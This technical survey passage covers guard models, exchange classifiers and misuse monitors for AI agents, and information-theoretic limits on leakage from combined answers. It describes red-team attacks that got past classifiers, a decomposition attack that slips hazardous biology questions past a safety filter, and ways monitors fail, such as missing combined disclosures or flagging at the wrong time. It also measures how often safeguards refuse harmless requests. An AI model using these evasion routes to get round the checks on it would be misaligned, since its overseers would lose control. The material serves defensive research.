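On SafetyDrift, a benchmark where risk builds up gradually, DreamGuard flagged 96.3% of unsafe runs and 3.7% of safe ones. Those percentages could come from as few as 27 runs of each kind, and DreamGuard was trained on other runs from the same benchmark. On three other benchmarks, it flagged 74% to 77% of unsafe runs and 9.8% to 29.4% of safe ones.

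The most relevant test removed the running summary of earlier steps, so the model scored each step from only the task, the current observation and the proposed action. On the ASSE-Security benchmark, this version flagged every unsafe run, but it also flagged 73.7% of safe runs, compared with 9.8% for the full model. The summary therefore helped mainly by reducing false alarms. The F1 score fell only from 82.9 to 74.7 despite the large rise in false alarms, so comparing models at a fixed false-alarm rate is clearer.

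DreamGuard's timing measure counts a success only if the guard intervenes before the harmful step. On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard did so in 96.3% of unsafe runs, by an average of 3.63 steps. A guard that stopped every run at its first action would score 100% on runs where the harm came after that action.

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) labels three time points instead of one. The signal is the first step where the risk is visible, the boundary is the step that breaks the policy, and the last preventable step is the one after which intervening no longer prevents the harm. Suppose an agent writes someone's postcode in a draft report, looks up the same person's birth date, adds it to the draft and publishes the report. If the policy forbids putting both facts in one document, the signal could be the lookup, the boundary is adding the birth date, and the last preventable step is publication.

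The guard can let the agent continue, ask the user a question or stop the run, and its reward depends on the stage:

| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal, or in a safe run | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the signal until just before the boundary | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the boundary, if harm is still preventable later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between the boundary and the last preventable step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
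| At the last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Under this scheme, the guard loses reward for blocking the postcode before any sign of the birth date appears. The training algorithm compares each decision only with others sampled at the same point in the same run, so a later mistake doesn't count against an earlier correct decision.

Across five benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter version of StepSafe left 80.0% of safe runs alone and failed to intervene in time in 27.6% of unsafe ones. The 8-billion-parameter version failed to do so in fewer unsafe runs (21.7%) but also left fewer safe runs alone (74.8%). The corresponding figures were 78.5% and 32.7% for StepGuard, and 82.5% and 18.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the comparison.

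For the smaller version, Gu and colleagues report that 29.7% of first interventions in unsafe runs came at the last preventable step, 29.4% came one step earlier, and 19.5% came earlier still. The other 21.3% came too late or never. These figures do not measure when the interventions came relative to the signal, so some of the early ones may have been reasonable and others premature.

The study also includes a version of the matched harmless run, using 327 pairs that each contain an unsafe run and a safe run of the same task. StepSafe flagged only the unsafe run in 75.5% of pairs, both runs in 16.5% and neither in 7.3%. The untrained base model flagged only the unsafe run in 36.4% and both in 55.0%. The pairs cover only 36 tasks, so the result may depend heavily on a few of them.

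### Judging the whole exchange

Anthropic found harms of this kind when testing its own safeguards. Its earlier system used one classifier to read the user's prompt and another to read only the model's output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers obtained outputs that looked harmless alone but were harmful in light of the prompt. The team replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and keeps scoring the response in that context as the model writes it.

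Paid testers tried to get past each system and obtain detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack worked on a question if the answer met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer. The table counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight questions. Refusal rates are for real user traffic, and cost is relative to the earlier system.

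| System | Vulnerabilities found | Per million test queries | Refusals | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

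Reading the exchange cut both vulnerabilities and refusals by about half but took 50% more compute. The third system reduced the compute by having a small classifier read everything and pass about 10% of traffic to a larger one. The last system used a linear probe as the first stage, which passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second. The probe computes a weighted sum of internal activations that the protected model has already produced, so it takes almost no extra compute.

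The evidence on detection is weaker than the evidence on refusals because there were so few vulnerabilities. If the first two systems were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. The exchange classifier was also a larger model than the output classifier it replaced, so context may not explain the whole gain. In the often-quoted fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, the 0.38% is the figure Anthropic published in 2025 for its original system. The 0.073% in the table comes from the newer study's own version of that design.

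The probe's training method also affects how it scores the first half of a harmful pair. Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe must give a score at every token. Ordinary training would teach the probe to score *a* as partly harmful because some exchanges go on to *b*, as in Nikulkov's method. Cunningham and colleagues instead give most weight to the tokens where the probe's score is highest. A low score at the harmless start of a harmful exchange then adds little to the training loss, so the probe can treat *a* as harmless until *b* appears.

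The probe also averages its scores over 16 tokens during training and uses a similar running average in deployment, so a single odd token doesn't trigger a refusal. The averaging could also delay the response to a birth date, which is only a few tokens long, unless the score stays high on the text that follows.

### High AUC with poor timing

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), from the University of Oxford, provides the clearest comparison of monitors with and without the earlier context. It assembles about 6,200 agent transcripts and tests 17 monitor configurations on them. The harm builds up over several user requests in one group of transcripts, and starts with a malicious instruction in a tool's output in the other. The first group includes 582 transcripts in which harmless requests are placed between those that contribute to the harm, as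 in the long runs of the test protocol.

Each harmful transcript has a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. A monitor gets credit for timing only if its first flag falls inside the window. In one transcript, the window runs from message 25, where the agent commits to a first harmful action, through message 68, where it completes the goal. A first flag at message 1 is too early, and one at message 71 is too late.

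The table gives results for four monitors, all built on a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model. Detection rates are for cut-offs that flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts. In each cell, the first figure is for harm that builds up over several requests, and the second is for harm that starts in a tool's output.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUC | Detected | First flag inside the window |
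|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message only | The agent's action | 0.90 / 0.92 | 78.4% / 81.5% | 33.4% / 62.4% |
| Everything so far | The agent's latest action | 0.95 / 0.99 | 94.3% / 99.7% | 43.3% / 94.9% |
| Everything so far | The purpose of the tasks together | 0.96 / 0.52 | 95.6% / none | 16.6% / none |
| Quotations picked from everything so far | The quoted evidence | 0.95 / 0.99 | 93.2% / 99.5% | 49.5% / 90.0% |

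The first two monitors both judge the agent's action, so comparing them isolates the effect of context fairly well. Where harm built up over several requests, reading everything raised detection from 78.4% to 94.3%. The high figure for the monitor without context shows that most of these transcripts contained at least one message that looked suspicious by itself, so they don't test combinations of messages that look harmless individually.

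Detection on the remaining 21.6% is closer to the rate that the protocol calls for, because the first monitor flagged no single message in them. The second monitor detected 15.9 percentage points more than the first, so it caught at least 15.9 of those 21.6 points, or 74%. For harm that started in a tool's output, the same calculation gives at least 98%. These results are encouraging for prefix scorers, but they depend on one model's classification of which messages look harmless.

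A monitor's accuracy also depends on what it judges. The third monitor read everything but judged the purpose of the conversation instead of the agent's action. Its AUC on the second group was 0.52, close to guessing, and no cut-off kept its false alarm rate below 63%. The harmless transcripts in that group contain the same malicious instruction as the harmful ones, but the agent ignores it. A monitor that judges the text will therefore rate both as equally suspicious.

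When the harm built up gradually, the monitors were much worse at timing their flags than at detecting the harm. The best monitor placed its first flag inside the window in 49.5% of transcripts, and most of the rest came too early. Pramod and colleagues read a sample of these early flags and found that many were on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Allowing flags up to four messages early raised timing scores by 14 to 27 points. The timing figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the best cut-off on the test data. When they fixed it in advance, timing scores for this group fell by about 12 points on average.

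AUC cannot reveal this problem because it does not depend on when a flag occurs. A monitor that gave a high score to the first message of every harmful transcript, and low scores everywhere else, would have an AUC of 1 but never flag a message inside the window.

A further test used transcripts that match a harmful one until the agent refuses. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts with most models, well above the 10% limit.

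The window's position is uncertain because language models chose where it starts. When a second model relabelled 40 transcripts, it agreed with the first on the exact message in 67.5% of them. DreamGuard's human reviewers agreed on the exact harmful step in 80% to 88% of runs on the three benchmarks they labelled. A developer testing a combined harm can avoid some of this uncertainty by building the runs from known parts, so that the step that completes the pair is known in advance.

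### Estimating how often a rare harm occurs

A scorer's detection rate on constructed runs doesn't measure how often the harm will occur in use. The policy discussed earlier releases *a* and *b* independently, each in 1 in 100 responses, so it releases both in 1 in 10,000. To estimate this joint rate to within about 10% of its true value (one standard error), the developer would need a million ordinary responses.

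Importance sampling reduces the number. The developer samples from a second policy that produces the harm more often, then corrects for the difference by weighting each response. With π(y) as before and q(y) as the second policy's probability of response y, the estimate from n samples is

(1/n) × Σ harm(yᵢ) × π(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)

where harm(y) is 1 if the response contains the pair and 0 otherwise. On average this gives the true rate, provided that q can produce every harmful response that π can.

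If the second policy, q, releases each fact half the time, a quarter of its responses contain the pair. Each of those has a weight of (0.01 / 0.5)² = 0.0004, so the weighted rate is 0.25 × 0.0004 = 0.0001, the correct 1 in 10,000. About 300 responses from q give the same precision as a million did before. A model trained to produce a policy's bad outputs, like the second model in RePULSe, could serve as q.

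The advantage shrinks in long runs because the weight is a product over every choice the agent makes. Suppose each turn also includes a choice between two harmless actions that has no bearing on the harm. The real policy picks each action half the time, but the second policy picks one of them 60% of the time. This difference multiplies the average squared weight by 1.042 each turn. For 100-turn runs, the developer needs about 24,000 runs instead of 300. For 200-turn runs, the developer needs about 1.4 million, which is more than ordinary sampling requires. The second policy should therefore differ from the real one at as few steps as possible, ideally only where the agent decides whether to release a fact.

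The probabilities of tool and user replies cancel out of the weight if the replies depend only on the run so far, because each reply is then equally likely under both policies. The probabilities of the user's replies don't cancel if the developer also changes what the simulated user says. The weight must then include the probability that a real user would write those messages, which nobody knows.

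The second policy may also miss a route to the harm. If it always states the postcode but the real policy sometimes describes the street, the estimate leaves out those cases, and nothing in the sample indicates that they are missing.

Scorer errors can also badly distort the estimate. In the example, a response with neither fact has a weight of (0.99 / 0.5)², or about 3.9, nearly 10,000 times the weight of a response with both. If the scorer wrongly flagged one response with neither fact among the 300, the estimated rate would be about 130 times too high. A person should therefore check flagged responses before including them in the estimate, starting with those with the largest weights.

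## Measuring what separate answers reveal together

When the harm is disclosure, a developer can measure how answers interact without asking anyone to judge how bad each combination is. A formula from information theory gives the number of bits an answer reveals about a secret, and it also works for several answers read together. The answers may come from one response or go to different users. Set-level rewards address the case of different users in training.

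### Mutual information and its chain rule

Suppose half of a clinic's patients test positive for a disease. The clinic stores each result as a code, 0 or 1, and flips a coin for each patient to decide which code means negative. One assistant can look up the patient's code, and another can look up which code means negative for that patient. The patient is positive exactly when the two answers differ, so the secret test result is the exclusive-or of two random answers.

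The uncertainty about a secret S is its entropy, H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no secret with equal odds. The mutual information between S and an answer A is the average fall in entropy from reading A:

I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A) = Σ p(s, a) log₂ [p(s, a) / (p(s) p(a))]

Here H(S | A) is the average entropy of S that remains after reading A. Someone who reads only the patient's code still gives the disease a probability of 0.5, so that answer reveals 0 bits. The other answer alone also reveals 0 bits, but the two together reveal the result, which is 1 bit.

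The chain rule divides a total among the answers in order:

I(S; A₁, A₂) = I(S; A₁) + I(S; A₂ | A₁)

The last term is what A₂ reveals to someone who has already read A₁. Each term is a drop in the remaining entropy, so the sum telescopes, like the one for step scores. The table gives three cases, in bits. In the last case, the secret is which of 1,048,576 people a record describes. There are 1,024 postcodes and 1,024 birth dates, and exactly one person has each combination.

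| Answers | First alone | Second alone | Second, given the first | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's two codes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The same test result twice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Postcode, then birth date | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The postcode and the birth date each reveal 10 bits, and together they reveal 20, but only the pair does harm. The first fact leaves 1,024 candidates and the second leaves one, so equal amounts of information can do very different amounts of harm. A limit of 15 bits on the total would allow either fact alone but block the pair.

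Limiting what each answer reveals on its own does not limit what the answers reveal together. In the clinic example, both answers would pass a limit of 0 bits. If the secret were the exclusive-or of ten random codes, all ten together would reveal it, though any nine would reveal nothing about it. The total is limited if each limit takes earlier answers into account. If each answer reveals at most ε bits to someone who has read all the earlier ones, then by the chain rule k answers reveal at most kε bits. *Observer-Quotient Security* (2026) proves the same rule for a different measure, an observer's advantage in telling two possible secrets apart.

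Such limits are harder to enforce when a questioner chooses each question after seeing the last answer. According to *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026), the earlier guaranteed limit for this case either grew with the square of the number of answers or required noise set without using the data. The paper's algorithm adjusts the noise in each answer to the whole exchange so far, so the limit grows only in proportion to the number of answers.

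### A questioner with several agents

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested whether language models guard against combinations of this sort. They built 119 synthetic scenarios in which each agent held one table, such as one linking customer numbers to names, and knew what kinds of table the others held but not their contents. In one example, names, purchases and insurance claims together show that John is monitoring himself for a heart condition, though he has not been diagnosed with one. The scenarios covered sensitive and harmless inferences, both of which required several tables.

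The questioner was Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, and the researchers gave it a correct plan of what to ask each agent for. A real attacker would have to work out that plan, so the leakage approximates an upper bound, though a stronger questioner with the same plan might extract more.

In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of sensitive inferences that failed, and the second is the percentage of harmless inferences that succeeded.

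| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini-2.5-pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| The same, given the sensitive combination | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| The same, given past queries as well | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Agent infers the questioner's aim | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| One agent votes several times | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
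| Agents pool their histories and vote | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

With step-by-step reasoning alone, the questioner completed 68.9% of the sensitive inferences against Qwen, 65.9% against Gemini and 29.5% against GPT-5. Against Qwen and Gemini, it completed harmless inferences at the same rates as sensitive ones. These two models apparently didn't treat the two kinds differently, and many of the "blocked" cases were probably ordinary failures to finish the task.

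The chain rule implies that a defender needs to know what the questioner has already learned. Giving GPT-5 the past queries raised its blocking rate from 75.9% to 92.1% with almost no loss of usefulness, but Qwen's blocking rate fell when it was given them. As with AURA's driver, a model can have the relevant context and fail to use it.

Asking each agent to infer the questioner's aim blocked most leaks from every model, but it lowered success on harmless inferences by 2 to 13 points compared with step-by-step reasoning. Pooling the agents' histories and letting any one agent veto an answer avoided that loss. Patil and colleagues also measured how often a defence handled both a sensitive inference and its harmless counterpart correctly. The best result was 61.8%, for Gemini with pooled histories. With about 119 scenarios, gaps of a few points between the better defences could be due to chance.

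The defence prompts had a large advantage because they named the sensitive combination and stated that part of it was acceptable but all of it was risky. The scoring was also all-or-nothing, so a questioner who narrowed a secret from 1,000 candidates to two would count as blocked, though the answers had revealed about 9 of the 10 bits.

Leaks can be concentrated early in a conversation. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) reports 311 first-time disclosures through agents' behaviour in 970 multi-agent runs. Of these, 188 came between turns 1 and 3, or 94 per turn, compared with about 7 per turn between turns 10 and 20. But the count includes only disclosures of a protected value, so it misses partial information that builds up beforehand.

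### Agents working in sequence

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analyse a chain of N agents. Each agent has its own secret, Sᵢ, and passes an output, Oᵢ, to the next. An outsider sees only the last output. If the secrets are independent and each I(Sᵢ; Oᵢ) is at most εᵢ, they prove that the last output reveals at most

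2^(N−1) ε₁ + 2^(N−2) ε₂ + … + 2 ε_(N−1) + ε_N

about all the secrets together. With five agents and 0.1 bits each, the limit is 3.1 bits. They conclude that a chain amplifies leakage and that early agents need the strictest control.

The doubling comes from the method of proof, and the same assumptions give a tighter limit. The chain rule splits what the final output reveals into a part about the last agent's secret and a part about the earlier secrets. The first part is at most ε_N. The second must have passed through O_(N−1), which is independent of the last secret, so it cannot exceed what O_(N−1) reveals about the earlier secrets. Repeating this argument back along the chain gives a limit of ε₁ + … + ε_N, or 0.5 bits for the five agents.

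This is consistent with the clinic case, where both answers concern the same secret and the questioner reads both. It also means the theorem doesn't protect against someone who collects several agents' answers.

To limit leakage, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri add βᵢ × I(Sᵢ; Oᵢ) to the training loss for every agent, where βᵢ sets the strength of the penalty. They cannot compute the mutual information exactly, so they train a small network, T, to tell real pairs of output and secret from pairs in which they have shuffled the secrets. The estimate is

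average of T over real pairs − log(average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

The network learns to raise this number while the agents learn to lower it. With two agents built on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model answering medical exam questions, the average estimate per agent fell from 0.49 to 0.06, an adversary's failure rate rose from 42% to 81%, and success on harmless inputs fell from 95% to 89%. With five agents, the estimate fell from 1.05 to 0.14, the adversary's failure rate rose from 21% to 70%, and success on harmless inputs fell from 87% to 81%.

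These estimates average how much each agent leaks about its own secret. The doubling concerns the final output, so the estimates' growth with chain length does not confirm it. A low estimate can also mean that the network failed to detect a dependence that a larger one would detect.

The form of the penalty matters more for combined disclosures. It sums one term per output, each computed from that output alone, so like any such additive penalty it can miss what the outputs reveal together. If two agents each gave out one of the clinic's two codes, and the test result were the secret for both, the penalty would be zero. To detect the combined disclosure, each term would have to condition on the earlier outputs.

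### Impermissible information leakage

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, apply information theory to dangerous knowledge. They study an "inferential adversary", who asks harmless-looking questions and combines the answers, without needing the model to write anything forbidden. Their tests used 99 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and chemistry that a safety filter would have blocked. The target was Llama-3.1-70B, with that filter on its inputs and outputs. For each question, a small attacking model asked the target three sub-questions, read the answers, asked three more and then answered the original question.

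The researchers scored each attack by the change in the attacker's belief in the correct answer, from p₀ before to p₁ after:

leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

The logarithm alone would give the same value for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 as for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Multiplying by p₁ makes the value for the second rise 100 times as large.

On the biology questions, the attack scored 0.95 with Mistral-7B as the attacker, compared with 0.43 for PAIR, a standard method of getting past a model's safeguards. It triggered the filter an average of 0.34 times per attack, compared with 1.15 for PAIR. The attack also scored higher on chemistry (0.48 against 0.32), but that difference could easily be chance. With Llama-8B as the attacker, it clearly outscored PAIR on both subjects.

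This score also captures the interaction between a postcode and a birth date. After the postcode alone, the belief in the right person is 1/1,024, so the score is 10/1,024, or about 0.01 bits. The birth date alone scores the same, but the two together score 20 bits. Each answer alone scores so little because the score counts only the true person. Summed over all 1,024 remaining candidates, it would be 10 bits again.

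In their theory, Glukhov and colleagues sum the score over every answer they class as impermissible and average it over the responses the model might give. If every answer is impermissible, the result is the mutual information. Otherwise, the measure leaves out confidence in permissible answers, which they do not regard as a safety failure. Suppose the clinic objects only to someone learning that a patient is positive. Disclosing every result then gives 1 bit of mutual information but 0.5 bits of impermissible leakage, because half the patients are negative and learning that a patient is negative adds nothing to the leakage.

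### Randomised response and the composition bound

Glukhov and colleagues say that a mechanism provides information censorship if it keeps the expected impermissible leakage within a set limit, ε. Their example is randomised response, in which the system returns the model's answer with probability t and an empty string otherwise. To keep one interaction within ε, the developer sets t to ε divided by the largest leakage that any question could cause, or to 1 if the result is greater than 1. If an empty string is no use to a harmless user, the system keeps a fraction t of its usefulness.

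Over k interactions, their bound on the expected leakage is

kε + Σ I(Aⱼ; A₁, …, Aⱼ₋₁ | S), summed over j = 2 to k

The sum is a dependence term that measures how much each answer depends on the earlier ones once the secret is known. The bound is for a non-adaptive mechanism, which handles each question without any record of the others, because an adversary can open a new conversation for each question.

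In the clinic example, ε is 0 because neither code reveals anything alone. Given the test result, however, either code determines the other, so the dependence term is 1 bit. The bound is 0 + 1 = 1 bit, exactly what the codes reveal together. A developer who counts only kε would miss the whole disclosure. The dependence term is 0 if the answers are fixed or independent once the secret is known, but answers often depend on other unknown facts too, such as the clinic's coin flip.

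The proof is sound only when every answer counts as impermissible, as in ordinary mutual information. Suppose instead that only a positive result is impermissible, and that the two answers are fair coin flips that always match for negative patients and are independent for positive ones. Neither answer reveals anything alone, and the dependence term counts only positive patients, whose answers are independent, so the bound is zero. But two differing answers prove that the patient is positive, so the impermissible leakage is about 0.10 bits, which exceeds the bound.

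The postcode and birth date fit the sound case. Suppose the limit is 15 bits over two questions. Given the person, both facts are fixed, so the dependence term is 0 and ε can be 7.5 bits. Each fact leaks 10 bits, so t is 0.75. The bound limits only the average leakage, which is exactly 15 bits here, but the user receives both facts and identifies the person 56% of the time. A system that kept a record could release whichever fact the user requested first and refuse the other, which would leak 10 bits every time without identifying anyone.

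Tighter limits make the model much less useful. Suppose an adversary wants the answer to a four-option question, which carries 2 bits of information, and any one of ten questions to the model could reveal it. Even with no dependence term, a total limit of 0.5 bits requires an ε of 0.05 and a t of 0.025, so the model answers one question in 40.

Fresh randomness also helps a persistent adversary. Someone who asks the same question ten times has a 22% chance of getting at least one answer. If the system stored its first decision and repeated it, the chance would stay at 2.5%. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026) found the same pattern when firms disguised their figures before sending them to a model provider. Recovery of the true figures grew over 16 linked queries when firms used a new disguise for each query, but stayed near the single-query level when they reused one disguise.

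### Keeping a leakage budget

A budget that depends on earlier answers needs a record of them. If the developer keeps one record per user, the system has to recognise that user across sessions and accounts, and two users can still get around the budget by pooling their answers. Keeping one record per secret avoids both problems. If one user receives a person's postcode on Monday, the record for that person will still include it on Thursday, when a different user asks for the person's birth date. But one user's questions then use up the budget for everyone, and the budget cannot reset while the secret stays the same.

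*Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes such a ledger for private documents. As the model writes each token, the software measures how far the private material moves the token probabilities from a reference distribution and deducts that amount from the answer's budget. When little of the budget is left, the software reduces the private material's influence. A random six-digit code holds about 20 bits. With a budget of 5.8 bits per answer, the chance of guessing the code after one answer is at most 34%. Budgets add across answers about the same document, so this upper bound rises to 63% after two answers and 89% after three. After four, the bound no longer gives any protection.

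In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of agent privacy, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) list accounting for a whole session, rather than each query, as an open problem. They also find that leakage through combinations and inference across sessions are the risks existing controls cover least.

Every method here also needs someone to specify the secret in advance. Patil's strongest defences included it in the prompt, and the sequential training method needs it as a variable. Glukhov and colleagues' method needs a list of malicious questions, the impermissible answers to each, and a range of beliefs that the adversary might already hold. Those beliefs can change the result, since an adversary who already knows the birth date needs only the postcode to complete the identification.

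A budget also stops some harmless answers, partly because it counts the most that an answer could reveal. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) estimated that the actual leakage per token was only 17.0% to 18.8% of the amount counted. By that estimate, a system that stopped when its budget ran out would have leaked less than a fifth of what the budget allowed. Even with perfect measurement, some harmless users would be refused because they want the same facts as an adversary.

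Refusing to answer can also reveal information. Suppose an assistant has released a postcode from one record and refuses to give a birth date from another only when both records describe the same person. The refusal then reveals that the records match. Randomised response avoids this because its coin flip does not depend on the secret. To hide the match, an assistant that bases its refusals on the records would also have to refuse to give some birth dates of people whose postcodes it has not released.
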